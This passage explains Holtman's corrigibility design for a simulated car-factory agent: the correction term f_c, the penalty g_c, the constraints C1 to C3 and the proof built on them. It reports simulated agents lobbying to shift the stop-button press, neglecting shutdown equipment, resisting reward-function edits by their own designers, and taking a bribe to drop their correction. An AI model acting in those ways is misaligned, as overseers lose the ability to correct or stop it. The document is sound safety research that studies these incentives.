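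Because of discounting, the agent prefers to collect the bonus early. If it doesn't lobby, it makes ten petrol cars in its last action before the press, so the bonus is 40. That bonus arrives after six steps, so it is worth about 21.3 at the start of the run. With an lpower of 2, lobbying in the first two steps moves the press to the end of step 2. The bonus is then 36, but it is worth about 29.2 at the start. The agent gains 7.9 from the earlier bonus and loses 2 + 1.8 = 3.8 by making fewer cars.

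With an lpower of 0.5, the agent needs two lobbying actions to bring the press forward by one step. At best, this adds about 2.4 to the discounted bonus and loses about 3.1, so the agent doesn't lobby for an earlier press. Its good behavior at low lobbying power therefore doesn't show that the incentive is absent. The incentive exists at every setting, but at 0.2 and 0.5 the agent would lose more by lobbying than it would gain.

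In the trace for an lpower of 1, the agent lobbies in steps 2 and 3, then builds a full batch of ten petrol cars in step 4, just before the press. This looks odd, but it follows from the same arithmetic, because the full batch raises the bonus from 36 to 40.

### Starting from the present state

Holtman's f_c starts its calculation at the press. The last batch of cars already exists by then, and neither imagined agent earns or loses anything for it, so the bonus disappears. In the endless factory, the press is then worth exactly 200, regardless of what the agent built in the previous step.

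The starting point also matters for the gamble with the button-pressing arm. When f_c starts from the present state, it does not undo a lost gamble, so the agent gains nothing from building the arm but has no reason to avoid building it either.

f_c avoids the division by zero because it is calculated with the button pressed and only the reward function inside the agent changed, rather than by working out what would have happened if people had not pressed the button. The result is defined even if the press was certain from the start, so the design needs no quantum measurement and no device that occasionally blocks the signal.

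Replacing the reward function in this way relies on the assumption Holtman needed for his proof, that the world behaves the same whichever reward function the agent has. If this assumption fails, the imagined R_S agent might earn less than the real agent will earn after the press. If the imagined agent earned 60 in the endless factory while the real agent went on to earn 100, the correction would be 140 and the press would be worth 240, so the agent would again have a reason to lobby for an early press.

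## What the agent neglects and what it protects

When people press the button, the corrected agent expects the same reward as if it had carried on under R′_N, so it is indifferent to how well the factory can build electric cars at that moment. Holtman found that an agent with f_c alone lets that ability deteriorate, though it protects its reward function. Both behaviors arise because the two imagined agents in f_c have to use whatever equipment exists when the button is pressed, but their reward functions are always intact.

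### A petrol line that never runs

In one set of runs, Holtman let the agent stop production for a step to improve its assembly line, after which it could build 20 petrol cars per step instead of 10. Each run lasts 15 steps, and the agent knows that the people will press the button after step 6. It gets only one chance to improve the line, at a different step in each run. In the traces, `I` is the improvement and `P` is a step with 20 petrol cars.

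| Step with the chance to improve | Action trace |
|---|---|
| 3 | `ppIPPP#eeeeeeeee` |
| 4 | `pppIPP#eeeeeeeee` |
| 5 | `ppppIP#eeeeeeeee` |
| 6 | `pppppI#eeeeeeeee` |
| 7 | `pppppp#eeeeeeeee` |

Given the chance at step 6, the agent gives up its last ten petrol cars for a better line that it will never run. It does so because the correction depends on what an R′_N agent could still earn in the factory. With the better line, that imagined agent would earn an extra 20 in each of the nine remaining steps, so the real agent gives up 20 and its compensation rises by about 123. Holtman describes the compensation term as creating a virtual universe in which the agent does use the line.

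The agent also passes up investments that would increase its reward after the press. In a second set of runs, it could pause in step 3 to upgrade its electric production. It did so if the upgraded line could build 25 or more electric cars per step, but not if it could build 15 or 20. Before the press, ten petrol cars earn 20 under R_N, so a line that makes 20 electric cars is no improvement. An agent that took the press into account would have upgraded to that line. It would lose 20 by pausing but earn an extra 10 in each of the nine steps after the press, worth about 40 when discounted back to step 3.

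Holtman counts this among the drawbacks of corrigibility. Owners who announce a change of plan well in advance get no benefit from the notice, because the agent keeps investing in the old product until the button is pressed.

### Letting the electric line fail

The next experiment concerns equipment that already exists. A physical process will disable electric car production at step 10, and the agent can prevent this only in step 3, by an action that loses it one petrol car. Holtman compared three agents:

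| Agent | Protects the electric line in step 3 | After the press |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline agent | Yes, but also lobbies to delay the press | Builds electric cars |
| Corrected agent (f_c only) | No | Builds electric cars until the line fails, then does nothing |
| Full design (f_c and g_c) | Yes | Builds electric cars to the end |

The baseline agent saves the electric line because it expects to need it. The corrected agent expects to need it too, but gains nothing by saving it. Suppose that in the endless factory of the earlier examples, the line will fail three steps after the press. An R_S agent can then expect 10 + 9 + 8.1 = 27.1 instead of 100. The correction is 200 minus this amount, so it rises from 100 to 172.9, and the press is still worth 27.1 + 172.9 = 200. If the agent protected the line, it would make one fewer petrol car and gain nothing to offset the loss.

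This is the failure that Soares and colleagues described with their building machines.

### The penalty g_c

Holtman repairs it with a second term, which goes into the slot g and so becomes part of R′_N:

g_c = −10,000 if V(R_S, R_S x) < 5, and 0 otherwise

At every step before the press, the agent considers what would happen if an R_S agent took over the factory in its present state. If the R_S agent's expected value would be below 5, the real agent loses 10,000.

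In the experiment with the failing line, the people press the button after step 6 and the line fails at step 10, so the real agent would never incur the penalty before the press. It protects the line anyway, because the compensation in f_c is the value of carrying on under R′_N, and R′_N now includes g_c. An imagined agent that carried on would lose 10,000 in every step from step 10, because an R_S agent could no longer earn anything. The real agent gives up one petrol car in step 3 to avoid this drop in its compensation.

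Including the penalty in the compensation also keeps the penalty from giving the agent a new reason to lobby. If g_c counted only until the press, an agent with a broken electric line could escape the penalty by persuading people to press early. In the endless factory, a loss of 10,000 in every step is worth −100,000 in total, so carrying on with a broken line is worth 200 − 100,000 = −99,800. The compensation makes the press worth −99,800 too, so the agent can't gain by changing when the press happens.

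The 2015 list of desiderata does not mention equipment, so Holtman added a sixth: the agent must have an incentive to maintain the sensors and actuators it needs for at least minimally successful shutdown behavior. Strictly speaking, g_c conflicts with the fifth desideratum, which requires the agent to pursue its normal goal in all other respects, since a pure R_N agent would have kept the petrol car. Holtman treats this as a permitted exception. The designers set how much the agent will give up to stay correctable through their choice of threshold and penalty size.

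A threshold of 5 is low. One batch of ten electric cars earns 10, so a factory that could build only one batch would pass. In the endless factory, the value of the electric line could fall from 100 to 6 without any penalty. A higher threshold would protect more of the line, but the agent would use more resources to do so. If the electric line will fail whatever the agent does, the agent loses the same 10,000 per step under every plan, so g_c no longer affects its choices. Holtman's claim that the full design meets the sixth desideratum therefore assumes that the universe is not hostile to this goal.

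### A second line with its own controller

The fourth desideratum concerns the helpers an agent builds, which Holtman calls sub-agents. In his example, the agent can pause production to build a second assembly line, controlled by a sub-agent, that makes only petrol cars, ten per step. It can choose between two kinds of sub-agent at the same price. One kind stops production one step after the main agent sends it a signal. The other ignores all signals and builds petrol cars forever.

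The baseline agent builds the stoppable line because it accounts for the utility it would lose from petrol cars after the button press. The agent corrected with f_c alone is indifferent between the stoppable and unstoppable lines, and would presumably build the unstoppable one if it were slightly cheaper.

The endless factory shows why the full design builds the stoppable line. With an unstoppable second line, an R_S agent would earn 10 per step from electric cars and lose 20 per step on petrol cars, for an expected total of −100. That is below the threshold of 5, so the penalty applies. With a stoppable line, it would lose 10 in the first step, while the signal is on its way, and earn 10 in each later step, for a total of −10 + 90 = 80, well above the threshold.

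But g_c tests only the total. If the unstoppable line made four petrol cars per step instead of ten, the R_S agent would still earn 10 − 8 = 2 per step, or 20 in all, and the original agent would incur no penalty for building the line. The term therefore discourages building sub-agents that would ruin the outcome after the press, but it can miss those that would only worsen the outcome.

The full design also stops the second line later than the baseline agent does. The baseline agent sends the stop signal one step before the press, so that the line is already idle when R_S starts to apply. Both agents with f_c wait until people press the button, and the second line builds another ten petrol cars in the meantime. R_S scores these cars at −20, but both agents ignore that loss before the press.

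Holtman also tried to solve the sub-agent problem without g_c, by paying the agent only 0.9 of the correction. Some of what happens after the press then affects its decisions before the press. In the endless factory with a second line, the numbers are:

| Second line | Value of carrying on | Full correction | Value of the press with 0.9 of the correction | Loss at the press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
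| Stoppable | 400 | 320 | 368 | 32 |
| Unstoppable | 400 | 500 | 350 | 50 |

The agent builds the stoppable line because it loses less with it. But it now loses something at every press, and delaying the press reduces the loss. Delaying a loss of 32 by one step saves the agent about 3, while a step of lobbying loses it 2. In the simulation, this agent built the stoppable line and then lobbied in two steps, which moved the press from the end of step 6 to the end of step 8. This lobbying is much weaker than the baseline agent's. It would also be easy to miss, because with only one line in the endless factory the loss would be 10, and a one-step delay would save less than the agent loses by lobbying.

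### Engines that R_S does not count

All of these remedies depend on R_S penalizing the harm. Holtman gives a case where it does not. There, the sub-agent runs a line that builds only petrol engines, while R_S penalizes finished petrol cars and gives engines no score. An unstoppable engine line therefore leaves V(R_S, R_S x) unchanged and g_c at zero, so none of the agents in the previous experiment has any reason in its reward function to prefer an engine line it can stop.

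Designers could add a penalty for any unstoppable sub-agent that the agent has created. They would then have to define "created by the agent" and "stopped" without loopholes, and Soares and colleagues had already found shutdown hard to define. Holtman gives the example of a hobby club that the agent starts and subsidizes, whose members enjoy building petrol engines for the agent's cars. After the stop button is pressed, the agent would probably end the subsidy. It is less clear whether it has the right to disband the club, or whether it must stop the members from founding another with their own money. He suggests that something like property rights could mark the boundary. "Stop" could then mean reducing basic physical quantities, such as motion, in the parts of the world that the agent owns.

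He also says the problem would disappear if society made sure that sub-agents with a built-in stop function were always cheaper to build than those without one.

Holtman expects advanced agents to develop, by themselves, a preference for sub-agents that they can stop or assign to other work, and he relies on that preference. It is economically plausible, since an owner who can't stop an engine line loses money if demand for engines falls or a better use for the workshop turns up. But the preference is only as strong as the agent's expectation that it will want to change its plans for reasons of its own, and f_c keeps the button press from being one of those reasons. An agent that was sure it would always need engines, or that could save a little by leaving out the stop function, might not have the preference at all. Holtman recommends additional safety layers in case something neutralizes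 the preference, but his claim that the agent meets the fourth desideratum for this kind of sub-agent depends on that preference. In a 2019 forum discussion, he conceded that "hairy problems" remained with sub-agents and with changes to the agent itself.

### Which changes the agent refuses

The fourth desideratum also covers successors, the agents that result from changes to the agent's reward function. To see which changes the corrected agent would accept, Holtman gave it an action in step 3 that rewrote one number in its reward function and still produced the usual ten petrol cars, so making the change didn't reduce production.

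| Number that the action changes | New values to which the agent is indifferent | New values it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Reward per electric car before the press (originally 1) | 0.5, 1, 1.5 | 2, 2.5, 3 |
| Reward per petrol car after the press (originally −2) | 0.5 | 1, 1.5, 2 |

The agent refuses a change if the successor would act differently in a way that scores worse under the present function. Holtman calls such a change material. If a change makes electric cars earn 1.5 before the press, the successor still builds petrol cars, which earn 2, so the change has no effect. If it makes electric cars earn exactly 2, the successor might build either kind. The simulator then assumes the worse choice, so the agent refuses the change.

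The agent will thus let its reward function change as long as its behavior stays the same. It won't prevent a change that makes petrol cars earn 0.5 after the press instead of losing it 2, because electric cars would still earn more. This is harmless for an agent that foresees everything. An agent with imperfect foresight could accept such a change and later be put in charge of a line that makes only petrol cars. It would then run the line, although under the old R_S it would have stopped it. Holtman's proofs use a variant of the agent that leaves its reward function unchanged whenever an equally good action allows this.

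The same mechanism makes the agent protect the function from its own designers. If they discover a mistake in R_S before anyone has pressed the button and try to edit the number directly, the agent has as much reason to stop them as it would to stop a vandal, because f_c covers only changes made through the button. Holtman notes that the designers must therefore finish R_S before they start the agent. In his later design with an input terminal, the agent protects an outer reward function, but the goal inside it can be replaced.

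### Why an indifferent agent guards R_S

It may seem odd that the agent protects R_S, since it is indifferent to the press and lets the equipment that R_S needs fall apart. Holtman writes that the reason is hard to explain in a few informal sentences and gives a proof instead.

The proof compares two actions before the press. One is ordinary petrol production. The other produces the same cars and has the same effects on the rest of the world, but it replaces R_S with a materially different function, R_S^Δ. The current agent judges both futures by its own reward function R. At the moment of the press, it assigns them these values:

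- With R_S intact: V(R_S, R_S x) + V(R′_N, R′_N x) − V(R_S, R_S x)
- With R_S replaced: V(R_S, R_S^Δ x) + V(R′_N, R′_N x) − V(R_S, R_S x)

The last two terms are the correction, which is the same in both lines because the current agent calculates it with its own R_S. Only the first term differs, which is the value under R_S of what the successor will do after the press. A successor that follows R_S^Δ scores lower under R_S, so the second line is smaller and the agent keeps its R_S.

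In the endless factory, suppose the change makes petrol cars earn 2 after the press instead of losing 2. The successor would keep building petrol cars, which R_S scores at −200 in total. The correction is still 100, so the press is worth −100 to the current agent instead of 200. Damaged equipment lowers the imagined R_S agent's score as much as the real successor's, so the correction grows to cover the loss. A damaged reward function affects only the real successor, so the correction does not cover the loss.

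The proof assumes that the press has some chance of happening, because otherwise R_S is never used, and that the two actions are alike in every other respect. It also assumes that the successor with the changed function is itself corrigible, in a world that meets the constraints required by the proof of the whole design.

Since the two actions are otherwise alike, the proof shows that the agent prefers to keep R_S, but not how much it would give up to do so. That depends on how likely the button is to be pressed. Suppose that in the example above the people can press it only after the current step. If the chance of a press is 1%, the agent would lose 0.01 × 0.9 × 300 = 2.7 on average by changing R_S, which is more than the value of a petrol car. If the chance is 0.1%, it would lose 0.27, and one extra petrol car would be enough to make it change R_S. The protection is therefore weakest when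 the owners hardly ever expect to use the button.

The assumption about the successor also leaves out the case where an agent gives up f_c, so the proof does not apply to that change. The agent then becomes the baseline agent, which lobbies and so is not corrigible.

### The Weasel and the Cat

In the 2019 forum discussion, a commenter worried that a trained model might work out how to disable a corrigibility layer added afterwards. Holtman replied that an agent with his layer may well know how to disable it, but that this doesn't matter because the layer also gives the agent an incentive to preserve it. He made an exception for agents that succumb to an attack in a hostile universe, which his paper illustrates with two imaginary animals.

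The Unstoppable Weasel is a hypothetical animal that enters the agent's computing core and chews the wiring until the reward function is scrambled. It is based on a real weasel that shut down the Large Hadron Collider in 2016. No action can keep the Weasel out, so no agent in its universe can be corrigible. Any proof of corrigibility must therefore assume something about the world. Holtman's proof does this with constraint C1, which requires that the agent always manages to preserve its reward function. In a later forum comment, Holtman wrote that whether corrigibility is solved depends on the kind of corrigibility and on what counts as solved, and referred readers to the Weasel.

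The Bribal Cat, a relative of the Cheshire Cat, uses persuasion. Just before step 3, it offers the corrected agent some free petrol cars if the agent replaces f_c with f_0, the correction that is always zero. With an lpower of 0.6, the agent refuses 4 cars and accepts 6. The trace after it accepts, where `A` marks the acceptance, is

`ppA>>>>>>>p#eeee`

The successor lobbies in seven steps, and the people press the button after step 11 instead of step 6.

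A few free cars are enough to make the agent accept this successor because of the correction itself. The current agent judges the future by its own reward function, which still contains f_c, so a button press after step 11 is as good for it as one after step 6. The five additional steps of petrol production that the people didn't want are therefore no loss to the agent. It loses only the seven cars that the successor gives up while lobbying, which are worth 2 each, or about 9.4 in total when discounted back to step 3. Four free cars are worth 8, which is less than this loss, and six are worth 12, which is more. This agrees with the simulation.

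By this reckoning, agents with more lobbying power can be bribed with fewer free cars. With an lpower of 8, the successor needs only two lobbying steps to keep the people from pressing the button at all. The agent loses about 2 on these steps, so two free cars should be enough to bribe it. The corrected agent gives up its correction most easily in the case where a baseline successor would do the most harm.

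The agent also prepares for the bribe, because it can see the Cat coming. Holtman fixed the offer at 6 cars and varied lpower:

| lpower | Action trace |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | `ppA>>>>>>>p#eeee` |
| 1.0 | `ppApp>>>>>>>>>p#` |
| 1.5 | `<<A#eeeeeeeeeeee` |
| 2.0 | `<<#eeeeeeeeeeeee` |
| 3.0 | `p<A#eeeeeeeeeeee` |
| 4.0 | `p<#eeeeeeeeeeeee` |
| 8.0 | `ppApp>ppppppp>p` |

With an lpower of 3, the agent lobbies in step 2 for an earlier press, accepts the bribe in step 3, and the people press the button immediately afterwards. The successor then has no time to waste cars on lobbying. The agent gives up one car for this, worth 1.8 at the start of the run, and avoids a later loss of about 2.7. The agent lobbies while f_c is still in place, so the correction doesn't prevent lobbying when the agent foresees losing the correction.

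At 2 and 4, the agent brings the press forward to the end of step 2 and never takes the bribe. This is probably because the imagined R′_N agent would take the bribe. The free cars then become part of the compensation, and the real agent collects their value without giving up f_c, provided the Cat offers the bribe.

### A larger penalty and its side effects

Holtman made the agent harder to bribe by subtracting 10,000 from its reward in any step that changes its reward function. A petrol car is worth 2, so the penalty should raise the bribe needed by 5,000 cars, or 500 steps of full production. The bribe needed does rise by that amount, and the agent refuses 5,004 cars but accepts 5,006.

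A penalty of this size causes problems in a world more complex than the simulated factory. The agent would devote a lot of resources to protecting its reward function against very unlikely accidents, such as Holtman's example of giant meteorites. It would also be more vulnerable to threats. If an attacker demands two petrol cars and threatens to change the reward function otherwise, the agent compares a certain loss of 4 with a possible loss of 10,000. It does better to hand over the cars if the chance that the attacker will carry out the threat exceeds 0.04%. Without the penalty, and with the Cat's change as the threat, it would hand them over only if that chance were above roughly 40%. The penalty also applies to well-meant edits, so the designers would find it harder to repair the function except through the button.

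### After a successful attack

The simulations with the Cat are the main evidence on how the design behaves once an attack succeeds. Holtman finds them encouraging, because an agent that expects to lose its reward function tries to arrange things so that its successor will still serve the original one. But the original function does not reward any particular timing of the button press. With an lpower of 3, the agent's precautions led people to stop petrol production three steps earlier than they would have chosen. Holtman asks whether a clever attacker could exploit these precautions to do particular harm, and whether additional penalty terms could prevent this.

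He thinks it would probably be straightforward to reward the agent for raising an alarm when it calculates that it is likely to lose its reward function. Even without such a reward, an agent under attack would have reason to call for help if this made the attack less likely to succeed. But it would have no reason to call for help against the Cat without an explicit reward for doing so, because it gains from the bribe.

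The proofs show that two agents take exactly the same actions in every possible course of events, but this is no longer true once one of them can lose its reward function. Holtman suggests a weaker claim, that the agents act alike until one of them fails to protect its function. After what he calls a shallow search of the literature, he believed that nobody had yet worked out how to reason formally about such cases. He also expects that attackers might find surprising methods that rely on subtlety rather than force.

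## What the proof shows and what it assumes

Holtman's proof covers only agents that always keep their reward function, in worlds that meet two further constraints. This excludes cases where the Cat's bribe succeeds, because the agent then ends up with a different reward function. For the cases covered, Holtman proves that the full design acts exactly like one of two simpler agents, depending on the state of the button.

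Write π(r x) for the action an agent takes when its reward function is r and the rest of the world is in state x. R is the reward function of the full design, with its separate lines for before, at and after the press. The theorem has three parts, numbered after the desiderata they express:

| Part | Button in state x | What the full design does |
|---|---|---|
| D5 | Nobody has pressed it | π(R x) = π(R′_N x) |
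| D1.1 | Someone has just pressed it | π(R x) = π(R_S x) |
| D1.2 | Someone pressed it earlier | π(R x) = π(R_S x) |

An R′_N agent has no term for the button in its reward function. In the factory, its only goals are to make petrol cars and avoid the penalty g_c. Until the button is pressed, an agent with the full design builds and invests just as the R′_N agent would. From then on, it does what an agent whose only goal is to make electric cars would do in the same factory. This holds for any R_N and R_S that meet the constraints, whether people press the button early, late, at random or never.

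### Breaking ties

Exact equality can fail for trivial reasons. If blue and red cars earn the same reward, one agent might paint its cars blue and the other red. D5 would then be false, although neither agent had resisted anyone. Holtman therefore fixes how the agent chooses between equally good actions. An action in his model is a sequence of commands, so the agent can, for example, choose the shortest sequence, or the first in alphabetical order if several are equally short. Two agents that score every action alike will then always choose the same action.

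Before the agent breaks ties by length and alphabetical order, it applies another preference: if one of the best actions is certain to leave its reward function unchanged, it takes that action. Such an action must also stop anything else in the world from changing the function during that step. The preference is there because the corrected agent is indifferent to edits of its reward function that don't change its behavior. Without it, the agent could make such an edit and no longer hold R, then make another in the next step, and a proof would have to follow every variant that could arise.

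This preference applies only between equally good actions. If an edit brings even a fraction of a car more, the agent makes the edit.

The simulator doesn't use these rules, so the agent in the theorem is slightly different from the one in the simulations.

### The three constraints

C1 requires that in every state x, the chosen action leaves the reward function unchanged. It applies to the agents with R, R′_N and R_S, because the theorem compares the full design, R, with the other two. Suppose a vandal will get into the computer room and scramble the reward function unless the agent locks the door, and locking it doesn't reduce production. All three agents lock the door, so C1 still holds. The Weasel violates C1 because no action can keep it out. The Cat violates C1 because the agent could refuse the bribe but does better by taking it.

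C2 requires that the reward for a step not depend on which of the three functions the agent holds while it takes the step. Suppose that R_S paid an extra 5 per step to an agent whose stored function is R. In the endless factory, the real agent still stores R after the press, so it would earn 15 per step, worth 150 in total. The imagined agent in the correction stores R_S, so it would earn 10 per step, worth 100. The press would then be worth 150 + 200 − 100 = 250, while carrying on is worth 200, so the agent would have a reason to bring the press forward.

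Designers can easily avoid rewards like this, and Holtman notes that every reward function in his paper satisfies C2. Even the penalty of 10,000 for changing the reward function satisfies C2, because it compares only steps in which the function stays the same.

C3 places the same requirement on the physics of the world. If the agent takes the same action in the same surroundings, each possible outcome must have the same probability whether the agent holds R, R′_N or R_S. People may react to the button and the cars, which are part of x, but nothing may react to the contents of the agent's memory.

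This rules out some sensible precautions. Suppose an auditor reads the memory of every factory agent and immediately switches off any factory whose reward function has no rule for a stop button. The corrected agent passes the audit. But neither of the imagined agents in f_c has such a rule, so the auditor would switch both off and they would receive no reward. The correction is then 0 − 0 = 0, the same as the baseline agent's, so the corrected agent would lobby just as the baseline agent does.

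Holtman concedes that perfect blindness of this kind is physically impossible, but thinks designers can come so close that the difference doesn't matter in practice. His paper also contains a more complicated design that needs neither C2 nor C3.

Holtman found C3 hard to interpret. His later design, which has an input terminal, has a similar constraint. He explains that in a real machine, a sensor that directly reads the value the computer uses in its calculations would violate this constraint, but a sensor inside the terminal that reads a signal fully correlated with that value would not. He writes that this difficulty raises doubts about whether the agent in the model corresponds cleanly to anything people can build.

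### The proof

Holtman first uses C1 to shorten the agent's equations. In the full model, the agent scores an action by a sum over all possible next states, including those in which its reward function has changed. He drops every term in which the new function s differs from the old function r:

π(r x) = the action a that maximizes Σ p(r x, a, r y) × ( r(r x, r y) + gamma × V(r, r y) )

He makes the same cut in the equation for V. The cut is harmless there because V follows only the action the agent actually takes, and under C1 that action never changes the function.

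C1 doesn't justify the cut as he writes it in the equation for π. The agent compares all actions, including some that would change its reward function, and the shortened sum leaves out part of what those actions would lead to. Suppose the electric line in the endless factory has broken beyond repair, so that carrying on under R′_N is worth −99,800. An action that is certain to change the reward function has no terms left in its shortened sum, so it scores 0 and looks better than any other action, although its full sum would be −99,800 or lower.

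A simple repair is to have the agent use the shortened sum to compare only the actions that leave the function unchanged. By C1, the best action overall is always among them, so this restriction never excludes an action the agent would have chosen. The set of these actions depends on x and is the same for all three agents, so the rest of the proof still holds.

Once someone has pressed the button in an earlier step, only the last line of R applies, now and in all later states. Written out in full, the agent's choice is an endless nested formula of probabilities and rewards. C3 allows us to replace every probability in it with the one an R_S agent would face, and C2 allows the same for every reward, which gives the formula for an R_S agent. Since both agents break ties by the same rule, they take the same action, which proves D1.2. The same replacement shows that V(R, R x) = V(R_S, R_S x)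 in these states.

**At the press.** In the step after the press, the agent also collects the correction:

π(R x) = the action a that maximizes Σ p(R x, a, R y) × ( R_S(R x, R y) + f_c(R x) + gamma × V(R_S, R_S y) )

f_c(R x) depends on the state at the press, which actions can no longer change. The probabilities for each action add up to 1, so f_c adds the same amount to every action's score and cannot affect which action is best. By C2 and C3, the agent then takes the same action as an R_S agent, which proves D1.1.

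So far the proof has used only one property of f_c, that it depends on the state alone. The baseline agent's correction of zero also has this property, so D1.1 and D1.2 hold for it too. The baseline agent switched to electric cars in every simulation in which people pressed the button, but it lacks D5.

**The value at the press.** The size of the correction matters for the value that the agent assigns to the press. That value is what the agent will earn under R_S plus the two terms of f_c:

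V(R, R x) = V(R_S, R_S x) + V(R′_N, R′_N x) − V(R_S, R_S x) = V(R′_N, R′_N x)

The first term is what the real agent will earn, and the last is what the imagined R_S agent would have earned. C2 and C3 make the two equal, so they cancel, and the button press is worth exactly as much as continuing under R′_N.

**Before the press.** The agent's formula now branches into every possible future. In each branch, we replace the value of the first state in which someone has just pressed the button with V(R′_N, R′_N x). Up to that state, the agent's rewards are those of R′_N. Branches in which nobody ever presses the button need no replacement. Applying C2 and C3 as before then gives the formula of an R′_N agent, which proves D5.

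An example with an uncertain press shows why the agent no longer cares about the timing. Suppose that in the endless factory there is a 30% chance after each step that people will press the button, and that lobbying reduces this to 10% for one step. For the corrected agent, the next state is worth 200 whether or not they press:

- Build ten petrol cars: 20 + 0.9 × (0.3 × 200 + 0.7 × 200) = 200
- Build nine and lobby: 18 + 0.9 × (0.1 × 200 + 0.9 × 200) = 198

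The probabilities multiply equal numbers, so changing them achieves nothing. A baseline agent that never lobbies would expect 127 as long as the button is unpressed, but only 100 once someone presses it:

- Build ten petrol cars: 20 + 0.9 × (0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 127) = 127
- Build nine and lobby: 18 + 0.9 × (0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 127) = 130

It therefore lobbies.

Holtman's proof also needs the discount factor gamma to be below 1 and all rewards to stay within some finite bound B, so that no value can exceed B / (1 − gamma). He didn't state these conditions in 2019, but his July 2020 paper requires both. His 2019 definitions allow a gamma of 1. In the endless factory, carrying on and switching to electric cars would then both have infinite value, and the correction would be infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

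That paper proves a similar theorem for the design with an input terminal, using induction instead of the endless formula. An agent that runs for zero steps earns nothing under any reward function, so the values are equal in that case. If they are equal for agents that run for n steps, they are also equal for n + 1 steps. Letting n grow without limit gives the result for agents that run forever. The simulated factories close after a fixed number of steps, so neither condition matters there.

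### Which desiderata the proof covers

Holtman concludes that the full design meets all six desiderata if C1 to C3 hold, if the world allows the agent to avoid the penalties in g_c, and if the builders take some physical precautions. The support for the six is of different kinds:

| Desideratum | Support |
|---|---|
| 1. The agent shuts down after a press | Proved (D1.1, D1.2) |
| 2. It has no incentive to prevent the press | Proved that the correction removes the loss from a press; the rest depends on how people build the button |
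| 3. It has no incentive to cause the press | Proved that the correction gives no gain from a press; the rest depends on how people build the button |
| 4. Successors and helpers obey the button too | Proved for changes to R_S; simulated for some helpers; expected for others |
| 5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal | Proved (D5), with R′_N in place of R_N |
| 6. It maintains the equipment it needs after a press | Simulated, in a world that allows it |

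Desiderata 1 and 5 follow from the theorem, but "shuts down" means only that the agent does what R_S rewards. If R_S is badly written, D1.1 and D1.2 guarantee that the agent will still follow it exactly. D5 is an equality with R′_N, which includes the penalty, so it does not establish how much the penalty changes the agent's normal work.

**Desiderata 2 and 3.** D5 makes the full design do whatever an R′_N agent would do, and an R′_N agent may have its own reasons to interfere with the button. Suppose it would lock the factory gates at night to keep thieves out. The full design will then lock them too, and if the button is in the yard, people outside won't be able to reach it, just as if the agent had locked the gates for that purpose.

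Holtman tested how small an incentive would lead the corrected agent to press or disable the button. In step 3, the agent could press the button or disable it permanently, and either action multiplied that step's car production by a fixed factor. With a factor of 0.99, it did neither. With a factor of 1, it was indifferent between pressing, disabling and normal production. With a factor of 1.01, it always pressed or disabled the button, so a gain of a tenth of a car was enough. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because an R′_N agent would make the same choice.

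At a factor of exactly 1, the choice depends on the rule for ties. If disabling the button takes a shorter command than building cars, and neither changes the reward function, the agent disables the button. Designers can prevent this by building the button so that pressing or disabling it always takes substantial resources away from production. Holtman says this is typically not very difficult.

The gamble with the button-pressing arm fails in the same way. In his simulation, building the arm took no resources, and the corrected agent built it and gambled whenever its chance of winning was above one half. He counts this as a failure of the third desideratum. Again he would make the arm take more resources to build, so that an agent that chose to gamble would do so without it.

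Holtman's 2020 paper includes a harder case. People who see the agent still building petrol cars after the button press conclude that something has broken, and after three steps they wreck the petrol machinery. The real agent would never provoke them, because it obeys the press. But the imagined agent in its correction ignores the press and loses its machinery. This reduces the compensation, and at lobbying power levels from 0.4 to 0.8 the real agent lobbies to delay the press.

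This agent also satisfies the theorem, since an agent with only the petrol goal would have the same reason to delay. A more expensive button wouldn't help, because the agent never touches the button. Holtman doubts that designers can fully remove this leftover incentive in all real cases.

**Desideratum 4.** Under C1, the agent keeps its reward function by assumption. The separate proof about R_S shows that the agent strictly prefers to keep it, which is a reason to expect C1 to hold when the agent has no opposing incentive.

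Neither proof covers helpers. For them, Holtman relies on the simulated second petrol line and on his expectation that advanced agents will come to prefer helpers that can be stopped.

The theorem doesn't support desideratum 6, because the proof never uses what g_c contains and would hold unchanged with g set to zero. The evidence for this desideratum is the simulated run in which the full design saved its electric line.

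### How much C1 takes for granted

Soares and colleagues objected in 2015 that their agent had no reason to keep its shutdown behavior intact. Under C1, the agent's reward function, which contains both R_S and the correction, survives in every state. C1 therefore assumes part of what people wanted from a corrigible agent, so the theorem can't be evidence that the agent will keep its safety layer. That evidence has to come from the separate proof about R_S and from the simulations.

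C1 doesn't assume the other results, though. In the simplest version of the factory, no action can alter the reward function, so the baseline agent satisfies all three constraints, but it still lobbies. D5 therefore depends on f_c and doesn't follow from the constraints alone.

The words "in every state" make C1 very strong. Several harmless situations violate it:

- **A tiny risk.** An action leaves the function untouched only if the chance of a change is zero. If cosmic rays have a one-in-a-trillion chance per step of flipping a bit in the stored function, whatever the agent does, then no action qualifies.
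- **A mistake the agent would never make.** Suppose the agent could open a door and let the Weasel in. It never does, but the state in which the door is open is still one of the states, and there the agent can't protect its function.
- **A harmless edit.** Suppose a vandal wants only to lower the reward for an electric car before the press to 0.5, and locking the door would take the agent one petrol car's worth of work. The agent leaves the door open, because the edit would make no difference to what it does.

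In these situations the theorem doesn't apply, although the agent would probably behave well. For the cosmic rays, we can roughly estimate the effect. No future in the endless factory is worse than about −100,000, so a one-in-a-trillion risk in each step changes the value the agent expects by around a millionth of a petrol car. Lobbying loses it a whole car, so it should still not lobby. But this estimate covers only one factory, and Holtman's theorem has no version that allows a margin for error.

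A more serious difficulty arises when owners halt an agent with a stop button, reprogram it and start it again, as Holtman describes. Reprogramming changes the reward function. If people will reprogram the agent whatever it does once halted, then no action leaves the function unchanged, and C1 fails. One can avoid this by treating the reprogrammed machine as a new agent, so that the old agent's run ends when it is reprogrammed.

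But the theorem then covers only a single correction. After the button press, the full design is exactly an R_S agent, and an R_S agent that can still act has the usual reasons to protect R_S. If the people in the factory later wanted hydrogen cars, the agent would have an incentive to stop them from changing its goal again. Holtman acknowledges that designers would have to write R_S so that the agent quickly accepts authorized updates.

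He also thinks some form of C1 is unavoidable, because no agent is corrigible in a world like the Weasel's. He left open whether C1 to C3 are the weakest sufficient constraints, and suspected that parts of them came from his notation. The design without C2 and C3 supports this suspicion, but it still needs its own version of C1.

Holtman says the proof needs C1 because he set out to prove an exact equality. Until someone proves a weaker result, the builders have to make C1 as close to true as they can by guarding the computer and adding the penalty for changes to the reward function.

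## Loopholes that remain around the button

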